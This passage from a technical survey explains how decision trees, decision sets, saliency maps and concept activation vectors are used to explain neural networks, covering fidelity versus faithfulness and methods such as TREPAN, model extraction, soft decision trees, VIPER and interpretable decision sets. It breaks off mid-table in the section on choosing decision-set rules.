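# Decision trees, decision sets, saliency maps and concept activation vectors as explanations of neural networks

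## What it means to explain a trained model

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a risk score. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rule that connects the two by adjusting the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Neural networks, which are used for image recognition and large language models, are the hardest models to explain. A person can inspect every number inside one and still learn almost nothing about why it produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretability, try to explain such models in ways people can understand.

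Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable to the extent that it can be explained in terms a person understands. They concede that a formal definition of "explanation" remains elusive, and in practice the word refers to very different things. Decision trees and decision sets are readable rules that imitate a network. A saliency map scores the parts of one input by their importance. A concept activation vector links a network's internal numbers to a human idea such as "striped".

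### The network as a function

An image classifier starts from a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. These numbers are its input features, as income and age would be for a loan model. The first layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the features, and each later layer computes another list from the previous one. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the layer's activation. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called the class's logit.

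Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, cut the network at some layer $l$ and write it as two functions:

$$f_l: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m, \qquad h_{l,k}: \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $f_l$ maps the $n$ input features to the $m$ activations of layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ maps those activations to the logit of class $k$, so the network computes this logit as $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. We can then ask how the logit depends on the input $x$ or on the activations of layer $l$.

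The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. The probability of class $c$ is $\exp(S_c)$ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Most explanation methods work with the logit, since a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall, as *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) notes. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the second logit falls to −2, the first class's probability rises to about 0.98, even though its own logit is still 2.

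Language models have the same structure. Their input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their output is a logit for every token that could come next. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) computes each logit by multiplying the last layer's activation, entry by entry, by a fixed list of numbers for that token and adding up the products.

The gradient has one entry for each input number, which is the rate at which the output changes with that input while the others stay fixed. Suppose a toy model has two inputs and the output $S = x_1 x_2$. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 0.3. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 adds 0.03, a rate of 3, while raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds only 0.001, a rate of 0.1. Judged by the gradient at this point, $x_2$ is the important input. At $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the rates swap, and $x_1$ becomes the important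 input by the same measure.

In a linear model, the rates at which the output changes with each input are the model's weights, so they are the same everywhere. A deep network is far from linear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate it near one image $I_0$ by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at $I_0$. The approximation holds only for small changes to the image. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, add that such a change may be impossible in the real world, and that a gradient doesn't show whether the model has learned any real cause.

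### Which question each tool is for

The toy example shows the difference between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global one covers the model's behaviour over many inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the local kind with the reasons a lender rejected a particular loan application, and the global kind with the key features that govern galaxy formation. They expect people to want global explanations for science and detecting bias, and local ones for justifying a single decision.

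People build a decision tree or a decision set to find rules that reproduce the network's outputs. A decision tree is a sequence of questions ("is the patient's blood pressure over 150?") in which each answer determines the next question, until the path ends in a prediction. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes each rule as an independent classifier, with no "else" connecting it to the others. A tree or set trained to imitate another model is called a surrogate. It is usually a global explanation, though one can also fit a surrogate to the neighbourhood of a single input.

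A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a single input matter to the network's output. It is so local that, as Lipton (2016) warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, moving a single pixel may give a very different map. Kim and colleagues imagine maps of two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one than in the other. Neither map shows how much ears matter to the class "cat" in general, so a person would have to look through many maps and form an impression. A map also shows locations without showing what the network does with them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

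Concept activation vectors directly test whether a human concept matters to a class. The user collects pictures of striped things, for example, along with random pictures for contrast, and gets a single number for how stripes bear on the class "zebra" as a whole. The training data doesn't need labels for stripes.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a statistic that summarizes a complicated function, as a mean summarizes a dataset. A statistic is useful when people know which question it answers. The question "which features are important?" is too imprecise for this, because different methods for scoring features give very different answers for the same prediction and so cannot all be measuring the same thing. The paper contrasts it with "what would need to change to get a different prediction?", which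 has a definite meaning.

### Post hoc explanations and readable models

All of these tools can serve as post hoc explanations, which explain a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly. Lipton calls this property transparency. It can mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that people can prove things about the training procedure, such as that it always reaches the same solution.

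Trees and rules do not automatically satisfy the first of these. Lipton points out that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree has two sizes to consider, since the path for one input may be short even when the whole tree is enormous.

Rudin, who builds readable models for medicine and criminal justice, argues that nobody should use post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) still present that trade-off as a general trend,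 but they grant that simple models do as well on simpler problems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the kind of data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features. For images, she claims only that some forms of readability don't reduce accuracy.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, still prefer readable models where they are feasible, but write in *Position* (2026) that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable design. For these models, post hoc methods are often the only ones available. Claims that a model is readable by design also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recall that researchers once took attention, a component of language networks that weights some words over others, to be an explanation in its own right, until later experiments cast doubt on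 this view.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose someone has trained a decision tree to imitate a network and wants to know how good the imitation is. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same output:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $g$ is the surrogate, and the bracket is 1 when their outputs match and 0 otherwise. Guidotti and colleagues note that this is an ordinary accuracy score with the network's outputs in place of the true answers. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists papers that made this kind of comparison as early as 1995.

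Faithfulness is a different property. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Such an explanation shows what the output depends on.

Rudin gives an example of a surrogate that has high fidelity but misstates what the model computes. The model uses age and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether a person leaving prison will be arrested again. Because age and record are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce most of the model's outputs with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are Black. Rudin thinks something similar happened when journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. ProPublica also found that COMPAS rated Black people who did not reoffend as high-risk twice as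 often as white people who did not reoffend. This objection does not apply to that finding, which comes from counting errors and requires no surrogate.

Low fidelity counts against an explanation, since a surrogate that gives different outputs cannot be computing the same thing. But a surrogate can match a model's outputs without computing them the same way, and Chlenski and colleagues measured something close to this. They tested how well one of eleven language models could stand in for another on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. First they compared how strongly each pair of models leaned towards yes or no. Then they deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the two models. They scored agreement by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median was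 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. Some of that gap arises because models easily agree on the right answer. For one pair, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, agreement on outputs fell from 0.66 over all questions to 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answer groups. Where both models answered correctly, agreement was sometimes higher for the effects of the deletions than for the answers. The study also compared networks only with other networks, so it gives little evidence of how large the gap would be for a tree.

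Fidelity also depends on where one measures it. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), the surrogate agreed best with its target at some distance from the case being explained, where most of the surrounding test inputs lay. A surrogate can therefore have high average fidelity but match its target poorly on the prediction that someone wanted to understand.

An explanation that is faithful to the model can still be inaccurate about the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely tracked a network's outputs but predicted the real quantity less accurately than the network did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

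A third property, plausibility, is how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show how badly plausibility can mislead. The system highlights random content words in the text when the model is right, and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to rely on the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there is always a counterexample somewhere.

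Usage varies, unfortunately. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for one, treats "fidelity" and "faithfulness" as synonyms.

### What people want explanations for

People accept many systems that give no explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either mistakes do little harm or people trust the system after long testing. They argue that the need for explanations comes from what they call incompleteness, meaning that people want something from the model, such as safety or fair treatment, that they cannot fully specify as a measurable quantity. Lipton similarly argues that people would have no reason to ask for explanations if a score on test data captured everything that mattered.

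Debugging is the most concrete use of explanations. Guidotti and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Lipton cites a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. An explanation succeeds in debugging if it lets developers find and repair the fault. When Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at about twenty organisations that used or studied explanations, the typical user was an engineer checking a model before release. People affected by the model's decisions rarely saw an explanation.

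An explanation used to check for a prohibited or spurious feature must be faithful to the model. In the 1970s and 1980s, a London medical school screened applicants with a program that had no field for ethnicity. Guidotti and colleagues report that it still discriminated by ethnicity, through surnames and places of birth. An unfaithful explanation could miss such a route, or invent one, as the surrogate in Rudin's example did. Bordt and colleagues would start with direct measures of fairness instead, and they think an explanation is better suited to finding out why a model has failed one.

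Deciding whether to trust a model is a less clear aim. Lipton observes that an accuracy figure is enough if trust only means confidence that the model is accurate. He suggests a more useful sense of trust that depends on which cases the model gets right. In this sense, people can trust a model that errs only where they would err too, because they lose nothing by relying on it. An explanation then succeeds if it leads people to accept the correct outputs and overrule the wrong ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may be unnecessary for this purpose, which fits the punctuation example.

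Other people want to use the model to learn about the world. In one of Lipton's examples, a model might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. But training rewards associations whether or not they are causal, so the result is a hypothesis that later experiments must test. A faithful account of a model that is wrong about the world would not help these people.

Ward's *Interpretability techniques*, guidance on the safety of autonomous systems, distinguishes understanding a harmful decision after the fact from predicting and preventing the next one. An investigator may need only a local explanation of the accident, while prevention requires some idea of how the system behaves on untried inputs.

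*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) makes this dependence on purpose explicit by defining the value of an explanation as the improvement it brings to a specified decision. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide on a biopsy using a scan, a model's risk score and an explanation of the score. Software computes the explanation from the scan and the score, so the explanation cannot add any information about the disease. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how scans relate to disease would gain nothing from it. An explanation can therefore help only by getting real people to use information they would otherwise miss, and testing whether it does requires experiments with people.

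Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about their goals for explanations, allowing several answers each. Of these, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, the same share named enhancing trust, 52.9% named debugging, and 8.8% named compliance with regulations. Only 11.8% had evaluated their explanations with a user study, and 23.5% had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who like these methods, since those who found explanations useful had more reason to reply. Even so, 44.1% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

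## Decision trees grown by querying a network

The simplest way to build a tree that imitates a network is to label the network's training data with its own predictions and give these examples to a standard tree-growing program, such as CART or C4.5. The program starts with all the examples in one group. It tries every available question, keeps the one that best separates the classes, and repeats this within each of the two new groups. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it picks each question without considering later ones. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly on every large problem, though *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) lists several recent exact algorithms.

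Each split in a decision tree leaves fewer examples in each group. After five even splits, 435 examples are divided into groups of about 14, which is too few to choose the next question well. But a tree that imitates a network need never run short of data, because the network can label any input, including made-up ones.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) builds on this observation with an algorithm called TREPAN. TREPAN uses the network only as an oracle, a source that returns a label for any input, so it works with any architecture and with other opaque models.

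Suppose the answers on the path to a node establish that a patient is over 60 and has chest pain. TREPAN generates patients who meet both conditions, and the network labels them. For the other features, TREPAN draws values with roughly the frequencies they have in the training data. At every node, however deep, it uses at least 1,000 real and generated inputs to choose a question. But it draws each feature separately, so a generated patient can combine values that rarely occur together. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) reduces this problem by re-estimating the frequencies from the training examples that reach a node, if a statistical test shows that the frequencies there differ from those higher in the tree.

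Most tree-growing programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node $n$ has the highest score

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is measured on those inputs alone. If 30% of inputs reach a node and the tree already matches the network on 90% of them, the score is 0.03. A node that only 10% of inputs reach, with 60% agreement, scores 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first. A user who stops the process early therefore has a tree whose few questions went where they promised the most extra fidelity.

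TREPAN's questions can combine several conditions. It uses m-of-n tests, which an input passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions. For example, "2 of {smoker, not under 50, high cholesterol}" is true for any patient who meets two or more of the three. To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and keeps adding conditions, with or without raising $m$, as long as each change separates the classes better.

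TREPAN makes a node a leaf when the network very probably gives the same label to nearly all inputs that reach it. To check this, it samples inputs until a second label appears or the sample is large enough to support that conclusion. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 inputs with identical labels are enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the label covers at least 95% of the inputs reaching the node. The user also limits the number of questions in the tree, which was set to 15 in the original experiments.

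Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on small networks, with at most one hidden layer, trained on four datasets. The networks diagnosed heart disease, recognised promoters (where the reading of a gene begins) in bacterial DNA, recognised protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA, and predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. All figures are percentages on held-out test data.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy (data alone) | TREPAN fidelity |
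|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned from the data alone on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. So the network's labels contained information that the tree-growing programs had failed to find in the raw examples. The trees are less impressive as explanations. On the promoter task, the tree and the network gave different outputs for one test input in seven, and the tree matched the true answers more often than it matched the network it was meant to describe.

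Craven and Shavlik measured readability by the size of the trees and didn't ask anyone to read them. TREPAN's trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions, against 155 for C4.5 on the protein-coding data. But a question with many conditions is harder to understand than a question with one. In Craven's thesis, which allowed larger trees, the promoter trees averaged 11.7 questions and 105.5 mentions of features, or about nine per question. When Craven removed the m-of-n tests, much larger trees for the promoter networks had lower fidelity than a single m-of-n question, so the trees' fidelity evidently came mostly from the complicated questions.

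Two other experiments in the thesis help interpret fidelity figures. In one, TREPAN imitated a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with a single question reached nearly 80% fidelity, and 30 more questions hardly raised it. The network's forecasts clustered around zero, so a tiny change in the input could flip "up" to "down". Yet trading on the tree's forecasts would have made nearly the same profit as trading on the network's. In the other experiment, a tree with four questions imitated a network that controlled lifts in a simulated building. The two agreed in about 90% of situations, and most of their disagreements came where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, so a 90% figure doesn't show how much the disagreements matter.

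### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also had the model label invented inputs, but they went back to testing one feature at each node. Each test is easy to read, but a condition such as "at least three of these five symptoms", which TREPAN can state in one node, needs many nodes.

The algorithm first fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. The mixture is a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre and width along every feature. Features vary independently within a cluster, but because the clusters have different centres, the mixture can reproduce some of the links between features, such as older patients having higher blood pressure.

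The answers on the path to a node confine some features to a range. To draw an input for that node, the algorithm calculates the share of each cluster that lies within those ranges, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that share, and draws each feature from the part of the cluster's bell curve that falls within the feature's range. Every input drawn this way reaches the node. An earlier method, born-again trees, drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not reach the node, which left few for the deeper nodes.

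The algorithm then chooses the question with the highest gain in Gini impurity. For a group of inputs that satisfy the conditions $C$, the weighted impurity is

$$H(C) = \Big(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big) \cdot \Pr[C],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's label for $x$. The part in large brackets is the chance that two inputs drawn at random from the group have different labels. The gain of a question is the group's weighted impurity minus the weighted impurities of the two groups it creates.

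Suppose the network labels 400 of 1,000 sampled inputs "high" and the other 600 "low". The impurity is $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$. A question sends 500 inputs left, of which 380 are "high", and 500 right, of which 20 are "high":

- On the left, the impurity is $1 - 0.76^2 - 0.24^2 = 0.3648$.
- On the right, it is $1 - 0.04^2 - 0.96^2 = 0.0768$.

Each side holds half the inputs, so the weighted total is $0.1824 + 0.0384 = 0.2208$, and the gain is $0.48 - 0.2208 = 0.2592$. Answering "low" for everything gives 60% fidelity on these samples, and the split raises it to 86%. The algorithm always splits the leaf that offers the highest gain. Splitting the right leaf can gain at most 0.0384, so the next split will probably be on the left.

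Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", which their procedure would grow if it knew all the probabilities. For any tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, with enough samples, the two trees agree on at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of inputs with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two questions tie for best.

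This guarantee doesn't limit how much the greedy tree can differ from the network. It holds even for a tree with only one question, however badly that tree describes the network. The greedy tree can also be a poor one for its size. Suppose a network outputs "high" when exactly one of two unrelated features is above its median. No single question about either feature separates the labels, so every gain is zero and the procedure stops immediately with 50% fidelity, although a tree with three questions would match the network perfectly. The theorem also covers agreement only on inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from the inputs the network receives in use.

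How closely the trees match real networks therefore has to be measured. Bastani and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and treated the network's labels as the truth. For networks trained on breast cancer, dermatology and prostate cancer data, their trees scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842, compared with 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820 for CART trees. Their algorithm did better than CART in every comparison, though often not by much. A network that predicted students' grades was harder to imitate. The tree's mean squared error relative to that network was 4.27, compared with 0.40 for a tree that imitated a random forest trained on the same data. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, which may make it easier for a tree to imitate, but on the dermatology data the tree imitating the network had higher fidelity than the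 tree imitating the forest.

### What people read in the trees

Bastani and colleagues tested whether people could use the trees by recruiting 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, using either an extracted tree with 31 nodes or a rule list, which is a chain of if-then-else rules. They answered more accurately with the tree ($p = 0.02$), although it was much larger than the list. On a question about which part of the explanation mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. For a second model, which balanced a pole on a moving cart, the students did about equally well with a 15-node tree and a decision set.

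The study tested whether people can read a tree correctly, which requires less than understanding the model behind it. The researchers partly addressed this limitation by checking the expected answers against the models. On the four diabetes questions they could check, the tree's answer was correct for the forest all four times, and the rule list's answer was correct three times.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree rated those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that the patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who might have advised them on lowering their risk. Consistent with this, patients in that group with no previous visits had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital that used the forest to choose whom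 to help might have withdrawn preventive care from people who were at low risk only because they were receiving it. An overall importance score for each feature would have missed the pattern because it appears only within the subgroup. This is good evidence that a tree can expose a fault in a model, but the model here was a random forest, not a neural network, and it was weak, with an F1 score of only 0.24 on the true outcomes.

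*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, gives a smaller example with neural networks. They trained ten networks to identify the origin of wines, of which five did very well and five did badly. A question about chlorides near the top of an extracted tree was an almost perfect sign of a bad network, and it appeared in none of the trees from good ones. The researchers did not go on to repair the bad networks.

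### Soft decision trees

All these trees ask about named features, which suits medical records better than images. No one can learn much from "is pixel 312 brighter than 0.4?". Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replaced the question at each node with a learned filter, a list of weights with one entry per pixel. For an image $x$, node $i$ computes

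$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the filter, $b_i$ is a constant, $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is, and $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the probability of going right. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. Because the decisions are gradual, the training procedure can adjust every filter and leaf at once, as it would in a neural network, instead of fixing one question at a time.

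Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on a blend of the true labels and the network's probabilities. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% when trained on the blend. The network reached 99.21%. On a dataset of letters described by simple numerical attributes, the distilled tree reached 81.0% and the group of networks it was trained to imitate reached 95.9%, so the tree and the group must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the test inputs.

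The explanation for a prediction consists of the filters on the most probable path. Some of them make sense as pictures. For example, one node separated 3s from 8s with a filter that detected ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would close to make an 8. But a tree of depth eight has 255 filters, and each explanation involves eight of them, each computing a weighted sum over the whole image. Frosst and Hinton used a single path because averaging over all the leaves, though slightly more accurate, would make every filter contribute to each prediction. They also concentrated on spatial data, where a filter can be drawn as an image.

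They say the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, and they propose using it in the network's place rather than as a description of the network's reasoning. A person can then explain the decisions of the model in use, but that model is less accurate than the network.

### Trees that replace a controller

Replacing the network with a tree makes even more sense when people want proofs about its behaviour. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, an algorithm that extracts trees from control policies, which are models that choose an action in each situation, such as moving a paddle left or right.

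Unlike a tree for medical records, a tree that imitates a controller can take one wrong action and end up in situations that the network never reached, for which the tree has no training examples. VIPER therefore runs the current tree as the controller, records the situations it reaches, queries the network for the action it would take in each, adds the answers to the data, and grows a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

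VIPER also deals with the weakness of fidelity that showed up in Craven's lift experiment. Many control networks come with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. VIPER samples each situation in proportion to the gap between the best and worst actions,

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

VIPER weights each situation by the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If the best action has a value of 10 and the worst 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst has a value of 0, the weight is 10, and the situation appears a hundred times as often in the tree's training data. On the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that played perfectly. Without the weights, the same method needed 7,967 nodes to play perfectly.

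The researchers could then prove properties of the trees. In a simplified Pong, where the paddle plays against a wall, both the tree and the motion of the ball follow linear rules within each region of possible situations. The claim that the paddle never misses can therefore be written as a long formula of linear inequalities, and a standard solver can search for a starting position that violates it. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle wavered and could miss. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

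The original network did not have this fault, although nobody could say whether it had others. The network may not share the tree's faults, and a proof about the tree does not apply to it. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only if the tree is used as the controller in place of the network.

VIPER's trees are often too large for people to read, though verification doesn't require a readable tree. The tree for balancing a pole while moving the cart had a single question, but the tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's deep trees lack transparency in the first of Lipton's senses. The trees can also perform worse than the network. In the experiments in *DiPRL* (2026), they matched the network on pole balancing but scored 164 against the network's 283 on a simulated moon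 landing, and 0.55 against 0.97 on a task of finding a key and opening a door.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, verified the trees but intended to keep using the networks. They trained networks to steer teams of five to seven simulated drones that exchange messages, and extracted a tree for each drone. Fidelity was 78.2% when the features were the 14 raw numbers that a drone observes, and 97.9% with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. The choice of features thus mattered more here than the algorithm's refinement from TREPAN to VIPER would suggest. The trees met 16 of 18 formal requirements, including a collision probability of at most 1% (it was 0.3%).

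To carry these results over to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal simulated the original drones many times and found that the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is reassuring, but such a statistical check could be run without any tree, and the networks still have no formal guarantee. The trees are also not much of an explanation for a human reader, since each had about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15.

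### Recent extraction methods

Other recent work tries to raise fidelity or make large trees usable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses soft splits in local explanations. LIME explains one prediction by varying the input slightly, recording the model's outputs, and fitting a simple surrogate to them, with more weight on the closest variations. The surrogate is often a linear model or an ordinary tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos grow an ordinary tree, convert it into an equivalent small neural network, soften its splits, and fine-tune it to match the model. They report consistently higher fidelity on tabular data and argue that a person can still trace a path through the result. But with soft splits, several leaves can contribute to an output, so a single path no longer accounts for all of it. Frosst and Hinton avoided this by accepting slightly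 lower accuracy.

Some methods use a network's internals instead of only querying it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that this access can make extracting a tree faster than the best known methods that learn one from queries alone. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) constructs trees that are exactly equivalent to the network, but they may be too complex to understand.

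*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets people query a tree that may be too large to read. The software turns each path into a set of linear constraints. A user can add background knowledge to these and leave some features unspecified. In the paper's example, a small tree classifies a cup of water as liquid or not from the room's temperature and the warmth added by a heater. A user who enters a room temperature of −10 °C and leaves the heater unspecified learns that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The same kind of query can find the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse a decision. These answers are exact for the tree. When the tree is a surrogate, they apply to the original model only if the tree's fidelity is high for the cases in question, as State and colleagues acknowledge.

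## Decision sets that summarise a model in unordered rules

Each path through a decision tree is an if-then rule whose conditions are the answers along the path. To find out when a model outputs "depression", a reader has to collect all the paths that end in that label from across the tree. A decision set can list those rules together.

### Rules without an order

In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) define a decision set as a set of rules, each a pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ is a group of conditions that must all hold and $c$ is a class. An input that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's class. An input that satisfies none gets a default class, for which they used the most common class in the training data. If an input satisfies several rules, a tie-break is needed, and they used the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data.

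A decision list, or rule list, stops at the first rule that applies, so each rule applies only if all the earlier ones do not. In a list that Lakkaraju and colleagues learned from medical records, the third rule assigns diabetes to people aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2 (the paper evidently rescales BMI). Besides these two conditions, the first two rules exclude anyone who is a smoker over 50 with a respiratory illness and anyone at risk of depression. A reader has to keep six conditions in mind, and the number grows further down the list.

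The decision set from the same records has seven rules. One assigns lung cancer to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another assigns diabetes to smokers aged 60 or over with a BMI of at least 0.2. A 61-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3 satisfies both, so the tie-break selects the rule with the higher F1 score. Suppose the lung cancer rule is right for 50% of the people it applies to and covers 60% of lung cancer patients. Its F1 score is $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6) \approx 0.55$. If the diabetes rule is right for 70% but covers only 30% of diabetes patients, its score is 0.42. The model then outputs "lung cancer", although the diabetes rule is right more often when it applies. Someone who had read only the diabetes rule would have predicted the wrong output, because the rules don't state which one takes priority.

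So the rules of a decision set still interact where they overlap. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, the default label or the tie-break decided between 14% and 22% of cases. The default label has a similar drawback, because its only explanation is that no rule matched, and checking this means reading every rule. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) uses a stricter criterion, which counts an input as misclassified if no rule matches it or if matching rules predict different classes.

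In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) worked out when a reader can safely rely on a single rule. If no rule for another class can apply at the same time, the conditions of the matching rule are enough to determine the output. In decision sets learned with Orange, a popular toolkit, they found that on average about half of all pairs of rules with different classes could apply to the same input. These sets were large, with 175 rules on average. The check also counts a pair if any possible input satisfies both rules, however rare, so it doesn't show how often real cases meet a contradiction.

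*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) takes another approach to overlapping rules. Each rule gives a probability for every class, and the learning method discourages overlap between rules whose probabilities differ. Rules that match the same input therefore tend to give similar probabilities, so a reader who finds one loses little by missing the others.

### Choosing the rules

To learn a decision set, Lakkaraju and colleagues first run Apriori, a standard program that finds every combination of conditions shared by at least 1% of the training examples. Pairing each combination with each class gives the candidate rules. The algorithm then looks for the subset $R$ of candidates that maximises

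$$\lambda_1 f_1(R) + \lambda_2 f_2(R) + \dots + \lambda_7 f_7(R),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ set the importance of seven aims. In the table, $N$ is the number of training examples, $M$ is the number of combinations that Apriori found, and $L$ is the length of the longest one. The overlap of two rules is the number of training examples that satisfy both.

| Aim | Term |
|---|---|
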